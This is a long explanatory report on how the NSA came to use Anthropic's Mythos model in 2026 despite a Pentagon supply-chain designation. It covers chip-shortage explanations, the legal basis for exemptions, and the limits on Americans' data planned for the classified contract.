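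Warner spoke publicly and named his source, but he was repeating a conversation and arguing for a policy. The officials who corrected him were anonymous, may have been the same person, and had reason to play down weaknesses in classified networks. Their version is still more believable because it is more specific and describes a routine kind of security exercise. The Next Web pointed out that no one has claimed a real system was compromised. The NSA declined to comment to the Associated Press, and Anthropic has not disclosed what the tests found.

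### Glasswing and other arrangements

The official who spoke to the Associated Press said the tests of classified systems took place under Project Glasswing. That agrees with what Joshi heard about the red teams' authority to use Mythos, and with the single Axios source who said the NSA was a member of the program. The testers probably used Mythos Preview, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke.

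Anthropic offered Glasswing to organizations that would find and repair flaws, so offensive work, such as preparing a model for intrusions into Chinese or Iranian networks, fits the program poorly. If the Financial Times was right, the NSA and Anthropic probably had another understanding that covered this work.

There is some evidence that the NSA had an earlier arrangement to use Anthropic's models. When parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 in June, a person familiar with the situation told Defense One that it might still be able to use earlier versions "under prior arrangements". The source did not explain the phrase, which could refer to Wiles's authorization, supply through a contractor such as Palantir, or an unreported agreement. The district court noted that Anthropic had put substantial resources into securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers", so the NSA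 may not have paid in every case.

Wiles's authorization seems to have covered more than security tests. The Times linked it to a shortage of chips on classified networks, which matters most to an agency that wants to run a model regularly for many users. Officials also said that the planned contract would keep Anthropic's model away from Americans' data. That term would matter much more for a model that analyzed intercepted communications than for one that only searched software for flaws. The NSA may therefore have wanted an Anthropic model for ordinary intelligence analysis too, although the reports that place Mythos at the agency describe only cybersecurity work.

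## Why would a chip shortage favor Anthropic's model?

A shortage of the newest chips would favor Mythos because it could reportedly run on older chips, while the newest versions of ChatGPT could not. Chip specifications and the companies' announcements make that difference plausible. But the shortage better explains why the NSA kept Mythos than why it initially wanted the model.

### The reported mechanism

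In the Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, officials said the shortage had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks, because those versions require Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units. Each unit joins one general-purpose processor to two AI chips. Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but can also use "a previous generation".

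The agencies could not solve the shortage just by ordering more chips. The racks need coolant pipes and far more electricity than older data centers were built to supply, and according to Volz and Barnes, the agencies had not set aside enough money for such facilities in past years. Even if Congress had approved the $9 billion request at once, the agencies would have faced a significant delay. Amazon had announced that it would spend up to $50 billion to expand its government cloud, including its Secret and Top Secret regions, but it did not plan to start building until 2026.

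Volz and Barnes did not name the older chip. The most likely candidates are the H100 and H200, from Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. Amazon's cloud business announced in August 2024 that H100 servers were available in its Secret cloud (AWS, 2024). The H100 is therefore a reasonable guess, but the announcement does not show which chips the NSA used, especially for Top Secret work.

On 6 May 2026, about two weeks before the Times report, AWS (2026) made servers with eight Blackwell chips each available in a region of GovCloud, its unclassified cloud for government customers. The announcement lists no classified region, and these servers are much smaller than a Grace Blackwell rack.

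### Why a model can depend on a generation of chips

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. A large model can have trillions of them. To answer quickly, a computer has to keep the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. No single chip has enough memory for the largest models, so operators divide them among many chips.

The chips then have to exchange intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, so the speed of the links between them matters. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model work on each token. This reduces computation, but all the parts must stay in memory, and the data must travel to the chips that hold the parts needed for each token. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, attributes the Grace Blackwell rack's strength with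 such models to its internal links, which let dozens of chips share the work without using a slower network.

The number format also matters, because storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they need, at some risk to accuracy. Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, and SemiAnalysis lists their peak 4-bit speed as twice their peak 8-bit speed. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and H200 include 8-bit formats but no 4-bit floating-point format.

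An older chip can still store 4-bit weights and expand them before each calculation, which saves memory but gains none of the extra speed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a 4-bit format, and Nvidia says they fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of an H100. So a model made for newer hardware may also run on older hardware. When officials say that a model "requires" a certain chip, they may mean that running it on anything else would be too slow, too expensive or too much engineering work.

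### A worked example

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so this example uses a hypothetical model with two trillion weights, each taking up one byte. The weights fill two terabytes (TB), or 2,000 GB, before the computer stores anything about users' requests.

An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB of memory, according to Nvidia, so the model needs four of them. An eight-chip H200 server has about 1.13 TB (141 GB per chip), so two are just enough. One Grace Blackwell rack has 13.4 TB and could hold six copies of the weights.

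| | Four H100 servers | Two H200 servers | One Grace Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 32 | 16 | 72 |
| Total memory | 2.56 TB | 2.26 TB | 13.4 TB |
| Memory left after loading the weights | 0.56 TB | 0.26 TB | 11.4 TB |
| Link speed per chip, inside a server or rack | 900 GB per second | 900 GB per second | 1,800 GB per second |
| Link speed per chip, between servers | About 100 GB per second | About 100 GB per second | Not needed |
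| Shortest time to read all the weights once | 19 milliseconds | 26 milliseconds | 3.5 milliseconds |

The older servers can therefore run the model, but data moves between servers at about one-ninth the speed it moves within one. In the rack, all 72 chips communicate at full speed.

The memory bandwidth in the last row limits how fast the model can write. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the chips must read the full two terabytes from memory each time. Four H100 servers could then produce at most about 54 tokens a second for one user, and the rack about 288. Calculation and traffic between the chips would lower both figures, while a mixture-of-experts model would read less for each token. Part of the rack's lead comes from having more chips, but each of its chips also reads memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100.

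Even half of 54 tokens a second is faster than most people read, so a single analyst might not mind the older hardware. The disadvantage is clearer when many people use the model at once. The chips can read the weights once for a group of users, but they need memory for each user's documents and conversation. Once the weights are loaded, the H100 servers have about 17 GB per chip left for these, compared with about 158 GB per chip in the rack. An agency could free up memory by spreading one copy of the model over more H100 servers, but more of the traffic would then cross the slow network. It would probably need many more of the older chips to serve the same number of people.

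Nvidia, which sells the rack, projects a much larger difference. It expects the rack to run trillion-parameter models 30 times faster than H100 servers, assuming that each token must appear within 50 milliseconds. That strict limit puts servers that communicate over a slower network at a disadvantage. An agency using the model to process intercepted messages overnight would probably see a smaller gap. For training, Nvidia reports that the racks were three times as fast as Hopper systems in an industry benchmark and gave nearly twice the performance per dollar.

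The example fits what officials said about Mythos. A large model can run on the previous generation of chips but runs much more efficiently on the new one. The workaround is limited, though, because running Mythos on older chips would tie up many of them on networks already short of computing power.

### The hardware behind ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's account largely supports what the officials said about ChatGPT. The company wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (23 April 2026) that the model was "co-designed for, trained with, and served on" Grace Blackwell racks and their successors. It also used Codex, its programming agent, to improve how requests are divided among the computing cores inside each chip, which made text generation more than 20% faster. Some of that work might need redoing on different hardware.

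This dependence was only a few months old. According to Nvidia, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and deployed it on systems that included both Hopper and Grace Blackwell. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, ran entirely on Grace Blackwell. An agency with only Hopper chips might therefore have been able to run GPT-5.2 but not its successors, which fits the officials' reference to the "newest versions".

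OpenAI described the hardware it used to serve GPT-5.5 to its own customers, but it did not say the model required that hardware. OpenAI may have been able to adapt the model for Hopper, but that would have meant extra work to serve a small group of customers on isolated networks.

Anthropic spreads its models across a wider range of hardware. Anthropic (2026) wrote in April that it trains and runs Claude on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and uses the chip best suited to each kind of work. Semafor reported that Claude was running on a million Trainium 2 chips, most of them used to answer users' requests. Amazon planned to install Trainium in its classified regions as part of the expansion, so Claude may eventually depend less on Nvidia there.

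Anthropic also uses older Nvidia chips. In May 2026, the company said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. These include H100s, H200s and Grace Blackwell chips, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). The research group Epoch AI also estimates in *Colossus 1* that the site has a mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips.

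Anthropic had a commercial reason to be flexible about which chips it used. Volz and Barnes reported that the company was so short of computing power that Claude had had outages and Anthropic had at times rationed use of the model at peak hours. A developer with that kind of shortage has to use whatever chips it can get, and software written for several kinds of hardware is easier to move to an older government data center.

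None of this proves that Mythos ran on Hopper. Anthropic said the Memphis chips would serve Claude subscribers, who did not have access to Mythos, and it could have reserved the newest chips for its largest models. The Times report is the only source for the claim that Mythos works on the previous generation of chips, though the claim is consistent with how Anthropic runs its other models.

### What else could the NSA have used?

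*Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists eight companies with agreements to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Martin had counted seven. The agreements described what the Pentagon planned to install but did not give agencies the chips to run it.

Google was probably the strongest alternative. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced that intelligence agencies could use an isolated version of Google's cloud for work at both levels. Google also says its Gemini models can run on older Hopper chips as well as Blackwell chips in customers' own data centers, so Anthropic was not the only leading developer whose models could run on older hardware.

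Gemini, however, would have required separate Google systems, because the agencies ran most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud, where Claude was available. Google Cloud announced its latest Gemini models for such systems on Blackwell chips, and only in the Flash line, which is built for speed and low cost. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* relayed a report that Google and the Pentagon were discussing adding racks of AI chips for Gemini in classified settings and installing the first TPUs there. They would have had less reason for such talks if Google's existing classified hardware had been sufficient.

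The NSA could also have downloaded a model such as gpt-oss and run it without a new contract with OpenAI. Doing so would have solved the hardware problem but not the problem officials described, because gpt-oss was older and weaker than the frontier models the agencies wanted.

The other workaround in the Times report, working on unclassified networks, would have let the NSA use the newest models, but former intelligence officials warned that it could expose secrets. Even a question that includes no secret documents can reveal a secret. For instance, a request to analyze one foreign telephone system could show which country the NSA was targeting.

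The usefulness of this option would have depended on the task. The agency could examine widely sold software on an unclassified network because the software is not secret, though it would have to protect any flaw it intended to exploit. It could not safely put intercepted messages or the layout of its own classified systems on such a network. The shortage therefore mattered most for ordinary intelligence analysis and for tests of classified networks.

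### How much does the shortage explain?

The dates suggest that the shortage was not the NSA's original reason for using Mythos. Axios reported on 19 April that the agency had the model, four days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so the NSA cannot have first adopted Mythos because it was unable to run GPT-5.5. Chips may still have played some part. The agencies had lacked suitable data centers for years, and in February OpenAI had already released a model that ran only on Grace Blackwell. But none of the April reports gave a chip shortage as the reason.

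Those reports were about computer security, and Mythos's skill in that field is reason enough for the NSA to have wanted it. According to TechSpot, a person told the Financial Times that Mythos would help the agency get into foreign networks, an advantage unrelated to older chips. GPT-5.5 would also have interested the NSA. It scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, compared with 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenAI did not include Mythos in the comparison.

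The NSA also lacked a contract with OpenAI, so more chips alone would not have given it ChatGPT. If the classified networks had been full of Grace Blackwell racks on 22 May, Mythos would have run better than before, and the agency would probably have asked to keep it. Officials also seem to have wanted more than a stopgap, since they hoped to use the planned contract with Anthropic as a template for agreements with other companies.

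Mythos could run on older hardware, which made regular classified use practical, and the shortage made the model harder to replace. If Mythos had also needed Grace Blackwell chips, permission to use it would have been worth much less on networks that lacked them. This is a good explanation for why the White House let the NSA keep Mythos in May instead of making the agency wait for another supplier, but a weaker one for why the agency chose Mythos. The shortage gave the NSA no legal exemption from the Pentagon's designation.

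## How could the NSA use a supplier its own department had excluded?

No public document shows what legal basis the NSA had for using Anthropic's model on 22 May 2026. The simplest explanation is that the Pentagon had given its agencies until 29 September to remove the company's products, and that deadline had not passed. This fits Claude Gov, which the Pentagon was using before the dispute. But Anthropic released Mythos Preview five weeks after the designation, and a period for phasing out old software is a weak reason to adopt a new model. Among the known procedures, an exemption from the Pentagon's chief information officer would best explain the use of Mythos, but nobody has reported that she granted one.

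### The restrictions in force on 22 May

By that date a court had suspended three of the five measures against Anthropic.

| Measure | Status on 22 May 2026 | What it meant for the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | Suspended | No duty to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| Hegseth's directive | Suspended | No ban on dealing with companies that work with Anthropic |
| Section 3252 designation | Suspended | No exclusion of Anthropic under this law |
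| Section 4713 designation | In force | Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts |
| Removal instructions, reissued on 2 April | In force | Anthropic's products to go by 29 September, unless exempt |

Judge Lin in California ordered the suspensions on 26 March by granting a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the government agencies in the case from carrying out the president's order. It also barred the Pentagon and Hegseth from enforcing Hegseth's directive or the Section 3252 designation. Lin's accompanying opinion, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, listed 17 agencies. The list did not name the NSA, but the injunction applied to it as part of the Pentagon. The CIA and the Office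 of the Director of National Intelligence were not on the list at all.

Lin delayed the injunction for seven days, so it took effect on 2 April. The government appealed the same day, and Anthropic's answer was not due until 28 May, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Some agencies had reversed course by then, including the General Services Administration (GSA), which announced that it was restoring Anthropic's technology to its earlier status.

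Lin did not order anyone to use Claude, and she wrote that the Pentagon could still switch to other AI providers by lawful means. In April the government told her that the Pentagon had sent its leaders a memorandum on 2 April and would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). That memorandum was probably the second removal memorandum from Davies, the chief information officer, which has the same date.

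Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. Three judges refused on 8 April, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced. They weighed the harm that a suspension would do to the government against the harm that Anthropic would suffer without one. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, which they said raised "novel and difficult questions".

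The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they considered its losses mainly financial and uncertain in size, partly because Amodei had said the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers. They also cited evidence that the company had gained business from the publicity. They concluded that the burden of making the military keep "an unwanted vendor" of critical technology during a war outweighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

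The judges did agree to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they heard oral argument on 19 May, three days before the Times report. They ruled in September.

The refusal allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic but did not require it to. So on 22 May, no court order required the NSA either to stop using Anthropic's models or to keep using them. The obstacle was the Pentagon's own rules, which its officials could relax.

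### Buying a model and using one

Section 4713 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41* governs purchasing. It lets the head of an agency exclude a company that fails a supply chain requirement or whose bid is rated unacceptable for supply chain risk. The agency head can also find that the company is not a responsible supplier, or stop a contractor from using it as a subcontractor. All of these steps take place while the agency is buying something, and none requires the agency to delete software it already has.

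Congress dealt with removal in another part of the same 2018 act, which is now Section 1323 in the U.S. Code. That section provides for "exclusion orders," which keep a supplier out of purchases, and separate "removal orders," which take its products off government systems. This makes it harder to read a duty to remove products into Section 4713. The D.C. Circuit seems to have noticed a related problem, because in April it told both sides to address whether the government had taken any specific purchasing action against Anthropic.

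The distinction would have given the NSA only limited help. The law covers all types of cloud computing services, and a new order or a change to an existing contract can count as a purchase if the contract contains a supply chain clause. An agency that rents a model through Amazon's cloud may need such changes often. Free access, which the NSA may have had through Project Glasswing, fits the definition of a purchase less easily. But Davies had told staff to take Anthropic's products off all Pentagon systems, which would include a free model.

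According to A&O Shearman's *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026), the designation works mainly through a standard contract clause that requires a company to report any use of a designated supplier's products within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten. The clause may not have applied here, since Wiley Connect noted in April that the government had issued no exclusion order against Anthropic under the 2018 act. Given that doubt, a contractor such as Amazon or Palantir would probably have wanted written assurance before it gave the NSA a new Anthropic model.

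### The removal period

Military use of Claude continued after the designation, and the Pentagon never demanded that its staff stop using it immediately. CBS News reported in March that US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some of the department had barely begun by the time of the Times report. The Air Force issued its own removal order only on 21 May, the day before that report, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

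An NSA analyst who used Claude Gov on 22 May was therefore in the same position as many other people in the Pentagon, and needed no special permission from the White House. If Wiles gave permission anyway, that may have been because officials doubted that the removal period covered the NSA's work, or because they wanted to keep the model after September.

There was reason to doubt that the six months Hegseth had allowed for "a seamless transition" to another provider covered Mythos, since adopting a new Anthropic model in April did nothing to help the NSA switch. The NSA could have answered that the Pentagon had always relied on Anthropic for regular updates and that Mythos was the next one. That argument would be stronger for a new version of Claude Gov than for a model Anthropic was withholding from general sale.

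Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the agency already had Mythos on 19 April. Unless Wiles made her decision long before the Times report, either someone else had already allowed the NSA to use it or the agency had gone ahead without asking.

### An exemption from the chief information officer

Davies's March memorandum allowed exceptions, but she would consider them only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News, and the agency had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. She wrote that only she could grant an exemption. Reuters, which also saw the memorandum, quoted the phrase "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that he nevertheless expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

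The exemption probably still existed in May. Breaking Defense found Davies's April memorandum almost identical to the first.

The officials' account to the Times closely fits Davies's conditions. The NSA's work plainly supports national security operations. According to the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the agency had neither the chips for the newest ChatGPT nor a contract with OpenAI. It could therefore have argued that it had no viable alternative. Davies might have asked about Google, which had approval to run its models for Top Secret work. She might also have hesitated over the subject matter. Reuters reported that she had told officials to remove Anthropic first from systems that supported critical missions, and CBS News named cyber warfare among the key systems affected.

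There is no report that the NSA applied for an exemption, and the Times credited the permission to Wiles. The nearest thing to evidence of an exemption is a sentence in The Decoder from June: "The NSA delivery was exempt from that ban." The Decoder did not explain who granted the exemption or under what rule. The sentence may refer to a decision by Davies or to Wiles's authorization.

### A waiver or a narrower designation

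Ynetnews wrote that Wiles had signed a waiver, but Section 4713 has no waiver procedure. The waiver provision printed just after it in the U.S. Code applies to a separate ban on certain semiconductors, which does not start until December 2027. Under that provision, the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence can make exceptions for critical national security interests.

Hegseth could have let the NSA keep using Anthropic's model without a waiver. Under Section 4713, an agency head "may" exclude a supplier, so he can also choose not to. He has to specify which purchases his decision covers, and he can amend it later. Section 1326 of the U.S. Code makes each agency head responsible for deciding whether to avoid, reduce or accept a supply chain risk. So Hegseth could have kept Anthropic out of most Pentagon contracts and accepted the risk at the NSA.

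An exception like that would have been awkward for him because, before excluding a supplier, he had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Exempting one of the most sensitive parts of the department would have raised the question of why the rest needed a complete ban.

Nothing public suggests he made such an exception. According to Anthropic, the designation consists of Hegseth's post of 27 February, a notice dated 3 March and a written determination of the same date, which the company did not receive until 19 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the notice as covering the department's procurements in general and mentions no exception for intelligence work. A later amendment could have stayed secret, since the law allows classified determinations. Section 4713 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it excludes a supplier under the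 section, but not when it decides to keep one.

### The Director of National Intelligence

The NSA answers to two senior officials. The defense secretary has authority over it because it is part of the Pentagon. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates all the intelligence agencies, sets their priorities and prepares the National Intelligence Program, the budget that pays for much of their work. The two jobs overlap, and the U.S. Code (2008) has a section on the defense secretary's responsibilities in that program.

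Section 1323 gives the Director, rather than Hegseth, roughly the power to make supply chain rules for the NSA's most secret systems, which is convenient for the NSA. Under a regulation that FindLaw reproduces, an interagency council recommends exclusion and removal orders, and the secretaries of homeland security and defense and the Director decide whether to issue them. The homeland security secretary handles civilian agencies, the defense secretary handles the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director handles the intelligence agencies and systems for "sensitive compartmented information", the intelligence that even people with a Top Secret clearance need special approval to see. The council also sets procedures for approving exceptions.

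This division applies only to orders under Section 1323, which the Pentagon did not use against Anthropic. Lawyers in The National Law Review later referred to an "Anthropic FASCSA order", after the initials of the 2018 act, but they were describing the Section 4713 designation. Under Section 4713, each agency head decides for their own agency. The defense secretary decides for the NSA, even when the system is secret.

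A different law, for intelligence purchases, lets agency heads exclude suppliers "in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence", according to the U.S. Code. But excluding a supplier under that law would not cancel a designation that Hegseth had made under another.

The Director might have helped more by paying for the model. When one agency buys something for another, Section 1326 normally leaves the supply chain decision to the head of the agency that funds the purchase. If the Director's office or the CIA had bought the model and shared it with the NSA, the purchase might have fallen outside a designation that covered only the Pentagon's procurements. Volz and Barnes wrote that "Anthropic and the government" were finalizing the contract, which leaves open which agency would sign it, but nobody has reported such an arrangement. Even under one, Davies's removal instructions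 would still have applied to the NSA's own systems.

### What could Wiles order?

A White House chief of staff manages the president's staff and passes the president's decisions to the departments. No law gives the chief of staff the power to sign a contract for the NSA, exempt it from Davies's instructions or change a designation. Contracting officers sign the government's contracts. The power to exclude suppliers under Section 4713 belongs to the agency head, who can delegate it only to a few of the agency's most senior officials.

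Wiles's influence came from the president, who can tell a defense secretary to make an exception and dismiss one who refuses. If she was passing on an instruction from Trump, "authorized" is a fair word for what she did, but someone at the Pentagon would still have had to carry it out. If she was acting on her own, the Pentagon could have treated her permission as advice, though few officials would ignore the president's chief of staff.

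She had the best claim to speak about the president's own order of 27 February. The injunction had suspended that order, so the NSA did not need her permission to disregard it on 22 May. But the government was appealing, and if it won, the order could come back into force and the six months Trump had allowed the Pentagon would run out in late August. An assurance from the White House would have protected the NSA against that and reassured officials nervous about using a company the president had publicly denounced. By itself, it would have left Hegseth's designation and Davies's September deadline in place.

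## What was the classified contract supposed to contain?

The text of the planned contract is still secret, but officials described parts of it to the New York Times in May 2026. They said it would let the NSA keep its access to Anthropic's products and would leave out "any lawful use", the term that had ended the company's talks with the Pentagon. It would also keep Anthropic's model away from Americans' data. They said the White House wanted to use the contract as a template for contracts with other companies.

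The article, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted it, describes the limit on Americans' data in two ways that differ in scope. Officials spoke of a "carve out" to keep the agency from using the model "on Americans' data". Later the article says that spy agencies were comfortable with limits on using AI "to conduct surveillance on Americans". If an American emails a foreign official whom the NSA is watching, the agency can read the email without having set out to watch the American. A ban on using the model on Americans' data would cover that email, but a ban on using it for surveillance of Americans might not.

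Officials did not mention autonomous weapons, the subject of Anthropic's other limit. The contract may include that limit, or the two sides may have thought it unnecessary for an agency that mainly collects and analyzes signals. The phrase "Anthropic products" could cover Claude Gov as well as Mythos.

### Other companies' terms

Three weeks earlier, the Pentagon had announced agreements with other technology companies. The War Department release names eight of them. It says they will deploy their AI on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use" and mentions no other limit. According to the Times, the companies had accepted "any lawful use". The release lists intelligence among the purposes of the department's AI strategy but does not name the NSA.

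More is known about OpenAI's contract because the company published parts of it in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| | Pentagon's May agreements | OpenAI's contract, February and March | Planned NSA contract with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | "Any lawful use", according to the Times | "All lawful purposes" | Does not include "any lawful use" |
| Limit concerning Americans | None announced | No intentional domestic surveillance | No use of the model on Americans' data |
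| Does it cover the NSA? | Not stated; OpenAI's contract did not | No | Yes |
| Safeguards outside the contract | None announced | Filters run by OpenAI and staff with security clearances | None reported |

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic, and by 2 March the two sides had added language on surveillance. The Pentagon agreed that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The added language also ruled out deliberately tracking them with personal information bought from companies, which was one of Amodei's main concerns. So the Pentagon was willing to put some limit on surveillance in writing, at least in a contract that generally permitted lawful use.

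But the wording leaves room for dispute. The ban applies to "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and it begins by referring to existing law. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

OpenAI presented the exclusion of the NSA as a safeguard and said that serving such agencies would require a new agreement. By May, intelligence officials hoped that Anthropic's contract would lead to such an agreement. If other companies signed contracts like Anthropic's, a single developer could supply the same AI to the military under "any lawful use" terms and to the NSA under stricter ones.

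The plan also seems to conflict with Hegseth's January order to include "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. An NSA contract without it would apparently need an exception, unless an agency outside the Pentagon signed the contract. Officials did not explain how they would handle this.

### Why could spy agencies accept a limit the military refused?

Officials told the Times that the law already bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and tightly restricts what they may collect about Americans overseas. A contract that kept AI from being used to spy on Americans would therefore add little to the limits on these agencies. But the Pentagon wanted the military to have as much flexibility as possible.

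Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, later gave an explanation that fits this division. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing battles and developing weapons. Such limits would matter much more to the armed forces than to an agency that studies intercepted messages. But Michael described broader restrictions than the two Anthropic had kept.

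The officials' explanation is weaker for surveillance. If existing law meant the NSA gave up little by accepting the limit, the rest of the department should have given up little too, since it had also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had objected on principle, and the White House seems to have cared less about that principle in the NSA's case. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government was dealing with it.

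The explanation also oversimplifies the law. The NSA is not allowed to spy freely on Americans, but it lawfully holds a great deal of their data. A contract that kept Anthropic's model away from all of that data would considerably restrict the agency's work.

### How the NSA comes to hold Americans' data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, notes that this routinely brings in Americans' emails, messages and calls too. The government calls this incidental collection, meaning that an agency obtains an American's message because the American was in touch with a foreign target.

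The program has nearly 300,000 foreign targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, according to *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT filed in Anthropic's appeals case. It is unclear how many of these communications involve Americans.

Section 702 was in force when the Times described the contract, but it lapsed three weeks later. The House rejected a short extension on 11 June by 218 votes to 198, and the law expired the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Collection has continued because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program in secret, approved another year of it in March.

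That approval runs until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted Congress to renew the law soon, so that internet companies would not refuse to cooperate. Congress was still arguing in late November over whether to attach a renewal to a larger bill.

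The NSA runs many of its surveillance programs outside the United States under Executive Order 12333. These programs need no warrant, and Congress has not set detailed rules for them as it has for surveillance under Section 702. Americans' data often passes through or is stored on equipment abroad, so the NSA can collect it along with foreigners' data. The ACLU and CDT cite news reports from 2013 and 2014 that the agency was collecting almost 200 million text messages a day and recording every phone call in at least two countries. Those figures are more than a decade old and may not reflect current programs.

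In 2024 the NSA confirmed that it also buys Americans' web browsing data, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. The article was responding to an OpenAI executive's claim that the Pentagon had no domestic surveillance powers. A Pentagon manual treats information that anyone can buy as "publicly available" and lets staff intentionally collect such information about Americans when they reasonably believe a department function requires it.

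### One email and three possible limits

Suppose the NSA is watching a purchasing agent for a foreign missile program. The agent emails a woman in Ohio who sells machine tools to ask about a delivery and wish her well after an operation. The NSA could obtain the email under Section 702 or intercept it abroad under Executive Order 12333. Either way, the agency would then hold an American's name and details of her business and health, although she was never its target.

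The table shows how three possible versions of the contract's limit would apply to several ways an analyst might use Anthropic's model on this email. The versions are illustrations, since officials did not give the actual wording.

| What the analyst asks the model to do | No Americans' data at all | No searches for Americans | No deliberate surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the agent's email | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
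| Summarize all the agent's correspondence, including the seller's replies | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Narrow that correspondence to the seller's messages | Barred | Disputed | Unclear |
| Search the whole database for the seller's name | Barred | Barred | May depend on the purpose |
| Track the seller with purchased phone location data | Barred | Barred | Barred |

A complete ban would protect the seller best, but it would be hard to apply. An email address does not show whether its owner is American, so the NSA would have to sort its messages before giving any to the model, and it would make mistakes. The ban would also make the model less useful. The Times reported that AI is particularly valuable for finding intercepted messages that analysts have overlooked, and a foreign weapons buyer's emails to an American supplier are an obvious example.

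A ban on searches for Americans fits better with what the NSA does and with what Anthropic had reportedly accepted. The ACLU and CDT cite a 1 March Times report that Anthropic had not objected to its AI being used on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. If the company still held that position in May, the contract probably would not have kept the Ohio email from the model.

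Such a ban would still have to define what counts as a search, and the surveillance court reportedly faced a version of this question in March. Analysts had been using filters to narrow broader search results to particular people, including Americans. According to IBTimes UK, the Times reported in April that the court counted narrowing results to one American's messages as a search of that person and ordered the government to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department was appealing, and no outcome is public.

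A language model makes this distinction harder to maintain. An analyst could ask for a summary of the agent's correspondence, then ask what the seller had said about her other customers. The analyst would learn about an American without typing her name into a search box. A ban on searches could therefore allow much of what it was meant to prevent, unless the contract treated the follow-up question as a search.

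A ban on deliberate surveillance would resemble OpenAI's clause and restrict the NSA least. The analyst could say the purpose was to understand the missile program and any information about the seller was incidental. This might be true, but the model would still have processed her private messages.

The cybersecurity work that reporters have linked to Mythos raises the problem less often, because a flaw in Microsoft's software is not personal data. Tests of the government's own networks could still expose the files of employees, most of whom are presumably Americans, so a complete ban would need an exception even for this defensive work.

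### Civil liberties groups' concerns and the government's answer

The two civil liberties groups supported Anthropic's demand for explicit limits because, they said, government lawyers can decide in secret what counts as "lawful". For years the NSA collected records of almost every domestic phone call under a law covering records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The government secretly reasoned that nearly all call records were relevant because some might prove useful later. If a contract promised to keep AI away from "Americans' data", officials could weaken that promise in the same way, by interpreting those words in secret.

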